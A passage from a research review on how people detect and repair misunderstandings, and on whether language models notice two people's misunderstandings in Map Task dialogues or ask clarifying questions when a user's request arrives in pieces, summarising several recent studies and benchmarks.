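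Conrad and Schober found no such differences in their household survey, but only five interviewers used the conversational method, and the design ruled out the standard measure. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) later reported a larger test, a national face-to-face survey, in *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?* The conversational method improved answers without substantially or frequently increasing the correlation, and the slight increases did not cancel out the gain in accuracy.

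In a companion study, West, Conrad and colleagues sampled employed people from official records, which let them check the answers, and randomly assigned interviewers to one of the two methods. With both methods, differences between interviewers tended to come more from errors in the answers than from which people agreed to take part, so reading everyone the same words does not remove the differences between interviewers.

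### Creating signs of trouble

An interviewer knows the official meaning from the start, but most partners have to work out a shared meaning as they go. Researchers have studied this using a computer game in which two people in separate rooms guide each other through mazes by text chat. Gates block each player's path and open only when the partner moves onto certain squares. The partner cannot see which squares these are, so the players constantly have to describe locations.

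Players usually begin with descriptions such as "the sticking out part" and move towards rows, columns and finally coordinates such as "4,5". Coordinates are short, but the players must agree on which corner to start from, whether to count from zero or one, and whether to count gaps in the maze. Otherwise, both players can find "4,5" clear and still go to different squares.

*Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination* (Mills and Redeker, 2023) describes two earlier experiments in which the chat program interfered with repair. In the first, the program inserted questions such as "row?" or "huh?" that seemed to come from the partner. Players who received them used abstract descriptions less often and went back to describing visible features of the maze. In the second, the program made players' real questions sound more serious, for instance by turning "3rd?" into "what?", and players used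 abstract descriptions more often.

Both changes made the partner seem more confused, but they had opposite effects. This may be because a false "huh?" gives players a reason to abandon a description that was working, whereas an exaggerated "what?" comes when they really do disagree about something, such as how to count, and may push them to find out what it is.

In Mills and Redeker's own experiment, the program revealed some of the corrections that players made while typing. Players often changed a message before sending it, and their partners normally could not see these changes. If a player typed "top square" and replaced it with "top row", the partner might now receive "top square umm I meant row", while the player who typed it saw only "top row". The experiment compared 33 pairs whose messages were altered with 24 pairs whose messages were not.

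The estimated chance that a description used coordinates was 34% for pairs with altered messages and 2% for the others. These estimates are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 7% to 77% and 0% to 18%, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036). The pairs with altered messages also sent about a fifth more messages, and their odds of solving any given maze were about 60% lower.

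Visible corrections could help by revealing how a partner is thinking. One altered message read "two blocks from the left or uh right bottom", which showed that the sender had considered counting from the other corner. But many corrections only exposed typing errors and made messages harder to read. Mills and Redeker suggest that players may also have thought their partner was struggling and tried harder to be understood.

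They conclude that self-correction helps partners coordinate, but the evidence is mixed. Using coordinates is a sign of coordination only if both players read them the same way, and the pairs who used more of them did worse at the task that depended on this shared reading. Partners in the altered pairs were also no more likely to match each other's type of description, although nearly all pairs already did. The experiment shows that signs of trouble can change how people describe things, but not that the players understood each other better.

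### Whose fault was it?

Resolving a misunderstanding also depends on whether partners keep trying. In the eye-tracking experiment by Craycraft and colleagues, 16 students could see whether an unclear instruction was the speaker's fault. The experiment also measured how much effort the students continued to make.

Students looked longer at the speaker's screen after an unclear instruction than after a clear one, as if trying to work out what had gone wrong. They did this less as the session went on, and those whose guesses always counted as wrong gave up sooner. After a careless instruction, students looked at the shapes for less time on the next trial, even though the new instruction was clear, but they looked for longer if the unclear instruction had not been the speaker's fault. Craycraft and colleagues call this tit for tat, because listeners seem to stop making an effort for a speaker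 who makes none.

This evidence is weak because the study tested so few students, nearly all of them women on the same university course. Looking time is also an uncertain measure of effort, since someone who finds the right shape at once will look for less time too. If the effect is real, it could make hidden differences harder to repair. Two people with different goals may each seem careless to the other, and a listener who blames the speaker may stop looking for another explanation when she needs one. Speakers may respond in the same way. In an experiment by Kuhlen and Brennan, people telling jokes gave fewer details when a listener they had expected to be attentive turned out to be distracted.

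In ordinary conversation, nobody can look at the speaker's screen, so somebody has to supply that information. Telling partners that their goals differ supplies it directly. Disclosing an autism diagnosis may also supply it, although disclosure has had mixed effects on rapport.

### Remedies that work without suspicion

Partners ask clarification questions or make corrections in the next turn only if one of them suspects a misunderstanding. An interviewer who explains a term after a long pause must also suspect one, but the listener doesn't have to, which helps when the listener is confidently wrong.

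The interviewers who explained a term right after reading the question only needed to know that people disagree about what the term covers. They did not need to suspect anything about the particular respondent. Rewording a question in advance relies on the same knowledge. A general warning requires less, since the speaker need not know which word will cause trouble, but it leaves the listener to check everything.

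All of these worked in surveys partly because the designers had already written definitions that settled which meaning was correct. The accuracy figures measure how well respondents adopted those meanings. Two friends have no official definition of "Monday", and neither is wrong about how they use the word. The maze players were more like the two friends than like survey respondents, and the evidence that signs of trouble helped them is much weaker.

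Even when neither friend suspects a misunderstanding, they can prevent one by saying more than seems necessary. If the visitor had given the date of his departure as well as the day, his friend would have known which Monday he meant. Adding such detail to every remark would be tiresome, but it is worth doing just before someone acts on what they have heard, such as when the friend is about to book a table.

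## Can a language model see where two people have misunderstood each other?

A third person listening to the visitor and his friend might have noticed that they meant different Mondays and warned them. A language model that follows a conversation, as a meeting assistant does, could in principle do the same. To test this, researchers need conversations in which they know what each person took a phrase to mean. Much of the recent work uses recordings from the Human Communication Research Centre (HCRC) Map Task, an experiment published in 1991.

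### The Map Task

Two people each have a map of the same area, and neither can see the other's. One of them, the giver, has a route on their map and describes it aloud. The other, the follower, tries to draw the route on their own map. The collection contains 128 conversations about 16 pairs of maps, and the designers deliberately made the maps in each pair slightly different.

*Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) sorts the 267 landmarks by how they differ between the two maps. About half are the same on both. Some have two names, such as "cliffs" on one map and "sandstone cliffs" on the other, and many appear on only one map. Sixteen appear twice on the giver's map but once on the follower's. The copy missing from the follower's map is closer to the route, so the giver often has reason to mention it.

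In one conversation, the giver's map has two places called "vast meadow", and the follower's map has only the upper one. The giver mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower asks, "A vast meadow?" and the giver confirms it. The follower now has the upper meadow in mind, so they have misunderstood each other even after a clarification question, because they confirmed only the meadow's name and not its location.

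The follower then says the meadow is just below the blacksmiths and the carpenters. This description fits only the upper meadow, and the giver accepts it, so they now mean the same place. But later the giver mentions "a vast meadow" again, this time meaning the lower one, and the follower cannot find it.

Such relapses are common. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, followed each landmark through each conversation. When a landmark appeared twice on the giver's map, partners who had agreed on it later lost that agreement in 39% of cases, compared with 10% for landmarks that were the same on both maps. So even after two people have sorted out "vast meadow", an observer cannot assume they will continue to agree on it.

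### Recording what each person understood

The original Map Task annotations gave both meadows the same label, which hid the misunderstanding. Li and colleagues instead recorded, for each phrase, both the landmark the speaker meant and the one the partner took it to mean.

Their scheme has five yes-or-no questions about each phrase. The first is whether the speaker is only asking whether a landmark exists or denying that it does, as in "Do you have a parked van?" If not, the next questions are whether the partner responded to the phrase at all, whether they took it in without mishearing it or asking for a repeat, and whether they linked it to a particular landmark. The last is whether that landmark is missing from the partner's map, so that they have to imagine where it is.

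The answers put each phrase into one of three groups. A phrase is aligned if both people have the same landmark in mind, misunderstood if they have different ones in mind, and pending if the partner has not yet linked it to any landmark. Pending phrases include both cases of non-understanding and routine questions about what is on the other map.

The researchers had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, apply the scheme. For each phrase, it received the landmarks on both maps and the transcript up to the end of the current leg of the route, and this text often showed how a confusion had ended. Of the 13,077 phrases, GPT-5 labelled 72.1% aligned, 26.0% pending and 1.8% misunderstood. The table shows how the misunderstood share depends on the maps.

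| How the landmark differs between the maps | Landmarks | Phrases misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Same on both | 132 | 0.2% |
| Different names | 20 | 1.4% |
| On one map only | 99 | 3.2% |
| Twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 16 | 12.0% |

One of the researchers checked the labels for all 504 phrases in three conversations. GPT-5 had answered every question correctly for 94.4% of them. Its most common mistake was to miss that the partner had identified a landmark, usually because the partner had shown this only indirectly.

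That is good accuracy overall, but it reveals little about the misunderstandings, for which the labels are least certain. At the average rate, 504 phrases would include only about nine misunderstandings, and the 5.6% error rate is three times the share of phrases labelled as misunderstood. GPT-5 also missed a serious confusion in another conversation, where the giver had mistaken the finish for the start and the two people's understandings differed for nearly half the dialogue. Li and colleagues think it missed this partly because it could see both maps and so overestimated how much each person knew.

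### Could be shared or already shared?

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) used these labels to test vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The model read a transcript with one phrase marked and answered whether the two people took it to mean the same landmark. "Yes" was correct for aligned phrases, and "no" for both pending and misunderstood ones.

The researchers tested five small models. Three were Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and two were Gemma3 models with 4 and 12 billion. The models had to answer in one word without reasoning first.

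The researchers varied how much of the conversation the model could read and what it learned about the maps. In different conditions, it saw both maps, one or neither, or read a description of them. In control conditions, it received blank grey images or images with landmarks from an unrelated pair of maps. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the five models in preliminary tests, answered correctly when it could read from the start of the conversation to the end of the current leg.

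| What the model received | Aligned | Pending | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 59.0% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| Both maps | 82.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| Giver's map | 87.9% | 44.1% | 37.2% |
| Follower's map | 87.2% | 41.9% | 25.5% |
| Lists of landmark names | 75.6% | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Lists and a description of the differences | 81.0% | 54.0% | 36.8% |
| Blank images | 22.0% | 91.3% | 86.6% |
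| Unrelated maps | 22.2% | 88.6% | 85.8% |

Seeing both maps raised the model's share of "yes" answers from 51.5% to 72.7%, which improved its accuracy on aligned phrases but reduced it on pending ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treated what the two people could share as already shared. For example, if both maps have a meadow, the model tends to answer "yes" even though the follower has not yet found the meadow. Written descriptions of the maps had much the same effect, while blank and unrelated images made the model answer "no" to nearly everything. The increase in "yes" answers therefore came from the maps' content rather than the mere presence of images.

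The model was also confident when it was wrong. With both maps, its average confidence was 91%, but it was right about only 52% of the phrases that were not aligned. People make a similar error when they overestimate how well a listener has understood them, although the model was judging someone else's success rather than its own.

The maps did, however, help the model tell misunderstood phrases from aligned ones. Without them, it answered "no" for 47% of misunderstood phrases and 41% of aligned ones, so a "no" was hardly a sign of misunderstanding. With both maps, it answered "no" for 46% of misunderstood phrases and 18% of aligned ones. The maps also made it answer "yes" more often. With both, it did so for 72.7% of phrases, close to the 72.1% for which "yes" was correct, so its mistakes in the two directions roughly cancelled out. Its tendency to see too much agreement is clearer when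 it had only one map and answered "yes" 79% of the time.

The model would still be unreliable at flagging misunderstandings. Given both maps, it was right 73.7% of the time, barely better than the 72.1% it would have scored by always answering "yes". In nearly half the cases where it answered "no", both people had understood the phrase in the same way.

It also had help from later lines of the transcript, which a live observer would not have. With both maps, accuracy was 69.4% when the transcript stopped at the line containing the phrase and 73.7% when it continued to the end of that leg of the route. The extra lines often include the partners' own repairs, which come too late to prevent the mistake.

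Results varied among the other models. Seeing both maps made Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B more likely to answer "yes", but made Qwen3-VL-4B less likely to. Gemma-3-12B answered "yes" only 11% of the time without maps and 23% with them. The Gemma models also read the hand-drawn maps less accurately, for example reading "picket fence" as "picker fence". A model that reads the maps poorly is less likely to be misled by them, so the results do not show a general tendency of vision-language models.

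### One map or two?

Zhu and colleagues tested larger models on 200 phrases from the same conversations. Half were hard cases about landmarks that appeared twice on the giver's map, of which 43 were misunderstood and 57 were pending. The other half were aligned phrases about landmarks that were the same on both maps. The models received the maps as text and the conversation up to each phrase.

The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only if a model finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. The scores for both maps are derived from the differences the researchers report.

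| Model | Giver's map only | Both maps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.90 | 0.43 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that having the right perspective matters more than having every perspective. The sign of a possible misunderstanding is that the giver has two meadows. This is easy to see on the giver's map alone, but with both maps it is one of many details to compare. The second map also shows that the partners share one of the meadows, which makes agreement look likely. When GPT-5 and Qwen3.6 missed a misunderstanding, they often listed both of the giver's landmarks in their written reasons and then concluded that the partners agreed.

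This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the question changed along with the maps. With both maps, the models had to say whether the two people meant the same landmark, but with only the giver's map, they had to say whether the phrase was underspecified on that map. The correct answer to the second question was "yes" whenever the landmark appeared twice on the giver's map, so a model can get it right by finding the same name twice in a list, without reading the conversation.

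The scoring also lowered the results with both maps. When the follower has not found the meadow, the two people are not yet referring to the same place, and the study of vision-language models counted "no" as the right answer. Here, the researchers counted flagging such a pending phrase as a mistake. Qwen3.6 flagged 88% of pending phrases. If those flags had counted as correct, its score with both maps would have been about 0.8 instead of 0.37.

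With both maps, GPT-5 flagged 35% of the 43 misunderstood phrases and Qwen3.6 flagged 51%. Llama-4-Scout flagged them all, but it also flagged every pending phrase and more than half of the easy ones. Some of these misunderstandings may have been impossible to identify at that point in the conversation. When the giver confirmed "a vast meadow", the follower had not yet said anything that pointed to the upper meadow, so even a careful reader could see only that a mix-up was possible. The researchers did not test how well people would do.

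A second experiment came closer to a fair comparison. The model identified the landmark a phrase referred to, first using only the giver's map and then using only the follower's. If the two answers differed, the phrase counted as a possible misunderstanding. For example, the model could choose the lower meadow for "a vast meadow" when using the giver's map, but could choose only the upper one when using the follower's.

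The 200 phrases included 13 misunderstandings that the partners soon repaired. With separate readings, GPT-5 and Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model from Google, both flagged all 13. When the models saw both maps at once, GPT-5 flagged 12, just one fewer, and Gemma-4 flagged only 5. A program that flagged every phrase would also have found all 13, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how often either method raised a false alarm.

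In the earlier results, however, Qwen3-VL-8B answered the same question in every condition and caught more misunderstandings with both maps than with either one alone. Extra information therefore does not always make misunderstandings harder to detect. A model may use that information better if it works out each person's interpretation before comparing the two, but testing this requires changing only what the model sees.

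### Stronger models and other conversations

The weak Map Task results are probably due in part to the size of the models. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) tested a simpler skill, picking out, from 12 to 18 similar pictures, the one a person had described. With a full description and no chance to ask questions, Gemini-3.1-Pro chose correctly 87.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 65.8%, but Qwen3-VL-8B only 33.6%. A model that often cannot tell what one speaker means is unlikely to judge reliably whether two people mean the same thing.

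Stronger models may therefore do much better on the Map Task, but picking the right picture requires tracking only one person's meaning. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, tested how well models track a group's shared beliefs. Three people each saw a different side of a Lego structure and together told a fourth how to build it. Language models then had to infer what the group had come to believe in common from records of what everyone said and did, and the researchers report that this was still difficult for the models.

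*Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues, 2025) covers real meetings in which people talked through automatic translation, each in their own language. Two annotators found 222 misunderstandings in 14 meetings, and the speakers showed no sign of noticing 43% of them. Faulty translation, delays and technical problems caused about 70% of the total, so most were unlike the confusion over the meadow.

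The researchers gave the transcripts to Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, and asked it to find the misunderstandings. They state that it found 77% of them and that 47% of its reports were correct. Their table suggests that these figures are swapped. It lists 122 misunderstandings that both the annotators and the model identified, 137 that only the annotators identified and 36 that only the model identified. By those counts, the model found 47% of the misunderstandings, and 77% of its reports were correct.

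The prompt made the task easier by telling the model to look for places where someone had to ask whether the other person understood. Such questions reveal misunderstandings the speakers have already noticed. Čechovič and colleagues do not say how many misunderstandings the model found that the speakers had missed, and they warn against generalising from such a small collection.

All these models were also reading conversations they took no part in, which puts people at a disadvantage too. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark in which one person told another how to arrange a set of pictures. The partners got almost everything right. People who heard every word but could not speak got about 80% right in the first round and 90% by the fourth. The speaker kept explaining until the partner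 understood, but did not wait for the other listeners to understand.

Wang and colleagues gave seven models transcripts of a similar game in which the human partners had made no mistakes. The three strongest models averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the pictures, and reading more rounds by the same pair did not reliably help. The researchers did not test human overhearers on these transcripts, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the models and the human partners comes from being an outsider. Unlike an overhearer, a model taking part in the Map Task could ask whether the meadow was above or below the blacksmiths.

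## Do language models ask or assume when a request is incomplete?

Suppose the visitor's friend types into a chatbot, "Find us a restaurant for dinner before he leaves on Monday." The instruction is incomplete because it doesn't specify which Monday she means, or perhaps the town and what he eats. The chatbot can ask her a clarification question, or it can guess and recommend somewhere. Guessing saves her time if the guess is right, or if she can easily see that it is wrong. But if the chatbot picks the wrong evening and leaves the date out of its answer, she may not find out until she arrives.

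### An early comparison with people

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people, using records of conversations in which people were giving emotional support, teaching English or persuading others to donate to charity. GPT-3.5 read each conversation up to a message from the helper, teacher or persuader, then wrote its own version of that message. GPT-4 labelled the clarification questions, bare acknowledgements such as "I see", and follow-up questions in both versions. Follow-up questions ask for more about something the listener has already understood.

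On average, the model's messages contained 77.5% fewer of these grounding acts, but the gap varied a lot. In emotional support, 27.9% of the helpers' messages were follow-up questions, compared with 10.8% of the model's. In teaching, the figures were almost equal, at 12.0% and 11.6%. The model never asked a clarification question in the emotional support or persuasion conversations, but people did so in only 3.1% and 0.3% of their messages, respectively.

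The researchers suspected that training was responsible, so they trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. Training on examples of instructions and good answers had no clear effect on how well the model's grounding acts matched the helpers'. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, made the match worse. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Preference training scores one reply at a time, so it can favour a quick answer even when a question would have led to a better answer one turn later.

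Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary did not solve the problem. In emotional support conversations, the share of its messages with follow-up questions rose to 42.3%, far above the helpers' share. Their timing improved somewhat, but its few clarification questions matched the helpers' no better than chance. Getting a model to ask more questions is apparently easier than teaching it when to ask them.

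### What happens in chat logs

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and 13,100 from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. They compared these with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each message using three groups of grounding acts.

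| Group | What it suggests about understanding | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | The partner has understood | Taking the expected next turn, acknowledging, asking a follow-up question |
| Disambiguating | Something may be unclear | Asking for or offering clarification, or overresponding (answering more than the partner asked) |
| Addressing | Something has gone wrong | Correcting the partner, rewording a request, starting a new chat with the same request |

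The researchers report that models were three times less likely than their own users to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. But the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the logs are not evidence that models clarify less than a human assistant would. The tasks differ, though, and the open-ended requests that people bring to chatbots may need more clarification.

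The evidence on follow-up questions is stronger. Chatbot users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models, whereas MultiWOZ users asked 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Models also overresponded in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. A long answer can sometimes replace a question. For example, a chatbot could list restaurants for both Mondays and let the user choose. But the user then has to read the whole answer, which helps only if it covers what she meant.

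Users corrected the chatbot or reworded their request in about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ. Problems also tended to recur. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message addressed a problem was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% if the previous message had also addressed one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but the logs can't rule out that some tasks were just harder or some users more demanding, which would produce the same pattern.

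### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues used the WildChat logs to build RIFTS, a test of whether models ask at the right time. They first trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read a user's request and, without seeing the chatbot's reply, forecast what the user would do next. They reasoned that some requests are so incomplete that the user will run into trouble whatever the chatbot writes.

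The forecaster was only modestly accurate. Given one request that led to a particular outcome and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers therefore kept only requests whose outcome it had forecast correctly, and chose those with the strongest forecasts. This gave them 1,740 requests in four groups of similar size.

| Forecast for the user's next message | Example request | Reply that counts as correct |
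|---|---|---|
| Addresses a problem | "I need to remove a heart" | Clarification question |
| Clears something up | "What causes tailbone pain?" | Clarification question |
| Builds on the answer | A request to name a technical blog | Follow-up question |
| None of these | A request to convert one type of computer code to another | Neither |

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On average, the models were right 23% of the time. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question but 2% of those that needed one. A program that never asked questions would score 24%, because 139 of the 578 requests in the test set need no question.

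The models answered almost everything straight away, but it isn't clear that this was always a mistake. A list of common causes is a reasonable reply to the question about tailbone pain, and a user may well ask for more detail because the list was useful. RIFTS infers what the model should have done from the user's next move, but doesn't test whether a clarifying question would have led to a better answer or saved the user time.

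The researchers also used a forecaster to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B to ask a question, which raised its score to 54%. They trained this forecaster on separate data, but it works the same way as the one that chose the test requests, so some of the gain may come from predicting the benchmark's labels. The result still shows that even a small model can ask questions selectively when another system identifies the requests that need them.

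### Requests revealed one piece at a time

To find out whether guessing leads to wrong answers, researchers need requests with a known right answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete requests from existing benchmarks and split them into pieces. One was a maths problem about Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. A user might reveal it in this order:

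1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
3. He wants 60.
4. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers after the third message will probably calculate 60 / 20 = 3 hours. The fourth message means that eight snowballs melt every hour. Jay therefore gains only 12 an hour, and the model has to replace its earlier answer with the right one, 60 / 12 = 5 hours.

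A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, revealed at most one piece of the request per turn, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation. The researchers did not tell the model being tested that the request would be incomplete. If the model gave several answers, they counted the best one, which gave it an advantage over a model that received everything at once and had only one try. The six kinds of task were writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents.

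The researchers varied how the same information reached the model. The second condition in the table is a control for whether the pieces still contain everything in the original request.

| How the user gave the information | Result |
|---|---|
| Original request in one message | The baseline |
| All the pieces in one message | 95% of the baseline score |
| One piece per turn | 61% of the baseline score |
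| One piece per turn, then a final message repeating them all | Better than one piece per turn, but below either single message |
| One new piece per turn, repeating all the earlier ones | Better than one piece per turn, but below either single message |

The average loss of 39% comes from more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Every model lost about a third to a half of its baseline score. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on maths. Warning the models that the request might be incomplete improved scores by only about 1%.

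In a smaller experiment, the researchers split 31 long requests into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did much worse with two pieces than with one. So the problem occurs even when users don't reveal their requests in unnaturally small steps, at least when the requests are complex.

Laban and colleagues suggest that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. They also found that models gave more weight to the first and last turns than to those in between. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

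### Lower ability or lower reliability?

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to see how much the results varied. They defined a model's ability on a request as its 90th percentile score, roughly how well it does in its best runs, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. When users revealed requests piece by piece, ability fell by about 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so they conclude that models mostly become less reliable rather than less able.

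This conclusion depends partly on the definitions, because answers on four of the six tasks were scored as either right (100 points) or wrong (0). Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it receives the whole request, but in only five when it receives the pieces. Its measured ability, the 90th percentile score, stays at 100. Its 10th percentile score falls from 100 to 0, so unreliability rises from 0 to the maximum of 100. Even two correct runs out of ten would keep measured ability at 100. On such tasks, a fall in the success rate will usually show up as unreliability, whatever caused it.

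Because results vary between conversations, a model that has gone wrong in one may well succeed in another. The researchers therefore advise users to start a new conversation and put everything they have said into its first message.

The experiment gives little evidence about whether models know when to ask. The simulated user revealed at most one piece of the request per turn, even if the model asked for several. A good question could affect which piece came next, but it could not get the whole request sooner. A person helping Jay could ask how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and whether any will melt, and get all the answers at once.

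Models do ask questions in this kind of test. In a version with questions about documents, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that models tried to answer in 44% of their turns and asked for clarification in 41%. They asked far more often than the 2% in the chat logs, probably because the opening message in a split request is often impossible to act on. "How long before Jay is ready?" clearly needs more information, whereas a request for a restaurant before Monday looks complete.

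### Did the simulated user cause the problem?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, give a different explanation, pointing out that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong guesses. If the model answers "three hours" and the user replies only that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the model may treat this as acceptance of its work so far, much as people take a fitting reply as a sign that they were understood.

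They also defend guessing. Developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive answers, so a model has reason to answer as if the user were typical instead of asking repeatedly. On this view, models can still do the tasks but fail to work out what this particular user wants. Liu and colleagues express the idea with a formula:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation so far, R is a response and I is a possible user intention. P(I | C) is the probability that the model identifies I as the user's intention, and P(R | I) is the probability that it then gives the response. The formula adds up the product of the two over every possible intention. Suppose a model correctly identifies what the user wants 60% of the time, and solves the problem in 90% of those cases. If it never gets the right answer when it misidentifies the intention, it will succeed in 0.9 × 0.6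 = 54% of conversations. Better problem-solving could raise this to 60% at most, while a perfect understanding of the user would raise it to 90%.

Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that rewrites what the user has said before another model answers. It works in three steps:

1. A model called the refiner compares failed conversations with single messages that led to a correct answer for the same tasks. It uses five examples of each kind of task and writes general rules about what the successful messages did differently.
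2. The mediator reads a new conversation along with these rules and turns it into one complete request in the user's voice.
3. The assistant answers the rewritten request.

The researchers tested this on the four kinds of task with right or wrong answers. They also put the pieces into a logical order, so that users would not change a detail before introducing it. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

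| Model | One complete message | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper prints 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with a complete message, but its scores on the four tasks average 91.1%.)

The mediator recovered between 57% and 62% of the loss, and results varied less from run to run. With GPT-4o-mini, summarising the conversation raised accuracy to only 54.7%, and storing and retrieving facts about the user raised it to 56.5%. Forgetting what the user said was therefore not the model's main problem.

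These results support the claim that the models could still do the tasks. Laban and colleagues would largely agree, since they found only a small drop in ability. But the results count against another claim by Liu and colleagues, that better models cannot close the gap because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention. The user has revealed every piece of the request by the last turn. Models that received the same pieces in one message did almost as well as with the original request, and the mediator had only the conversation and a fixed set of rules to work from.

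Liu and colleagues also cite the similar losses of large and small models as evidence that scale does not help. They put this loss at about 60%, but in the original results models kept roughly 60% of their score.

They also did not test a user who corrects wrong guesses, so they have not shown that the simulated user's silence caused the loss. The mediator may also have learned how this benchmark works instead of how a particular person talks. One rule it received was to take figures only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. This is good advice for any conversation of this kind, and it fits Laban and colleagues' explanation that models rely too much on their own earlier answers.

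### Removing the model's own answers

A more direct test of that explanation keeps the user's messages the same and removes the model's. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes such a test on 107 split database requests, with GPT-5.4-mini giving the final answer.

| What the model received before its final answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 56.1% |
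| A faithful summary of the conversation | 53.3% |
| All the pieces joined in one message | 63.6% |
| The user's messages without the model's replies | 69.2% |
| A request rebuilt from the user's messages, with any earlier work judged correct | 75.7% |

Removing the model's replies raised accuracy by 13 points, even though the user still had not corrected anything. The summary didn't help, probably because it preserved the model's mistakes. The researchers checked 340 such summaries and found none in which an error by the model was identified.

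Earlier answers can also mislead a model used to check them. In another experiment, GPT-5-mini rebuilt the user's request and added it to the conversation before the final answer. On maths problems chosen for their difficulty, accuracy was 80% when GPT-5-mini saw only the user's messages while rebuilding the request, 40% when it also saw the earlier answers, and 60% without a rebuilt request. These figures come from single runs on a small set of problems, but the results for code and database tasks also fell sharply.

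These experiments favour Laban and colleagues' account of what goes wrong. In the terms used for human conversation, the model's problem is misunderstanding rather than non-understanding. Liu and colleagues may still be right that an active user would prevent much of the damage, though this depends on how models respond to correction.

Deleting the model's replies works in these tests because the user's messages contain the entire request, but it is not a general solution. In real chats, people often refer to something the model wrote, for example by asking it to improve the second sentence. In a simulated customer-service task, models whose own messages were deleted also lost the results of their checks and solved none of the cases.

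### Newer models

Models released in 2026 still have this problem, although the size of the loss depends on the test. Chen, Chen and colleagues reran 414 of the split requests in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (September 2026). Average accuracy across eight models fell from 91.7% when the request came in one complete message to 55.4% when it came one piece per turn. The table shows the fall for three of the newer models.

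| Model | Code | Database queries | Tool calls | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96% to 93% | 94% to 43% | 87% to 41% | 95% to 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% to 88% | 94% to 42% | 95% to 51% | 95% to 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% to 95% | 93% to 36% | 94% to 38% | 98% to 56% |

All three did much better on code than on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may have helped, since people usually develop programs over many turns.

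Their averages can't be compared directly with the original ones, because they scored only the final answer and not the best one. They also did not test what happens when the user puts all the pieces into a single message. This matters most for the database queries, where five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43%, surprisingly close for such different models. The pieces or the scoring may make many of these requests hard to get right, whether the pieces come in one message or several. GPT-5.4-mini's score of 63.6% with all the pieces in one message also suggests that conversation is not the only cause of the loss.

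In one condition, the simulated user paused to ask two questions about a detail already given, such as why the number of bags of onions mattered. These questions added no requirements, but average accuracy fell by another 4.4 points. The simulated user was also as passive as the one Liu and colleagues criticised. Its instructions called it "inherently lazy" and told it to ignore anything the assistant had calculated or guessed.

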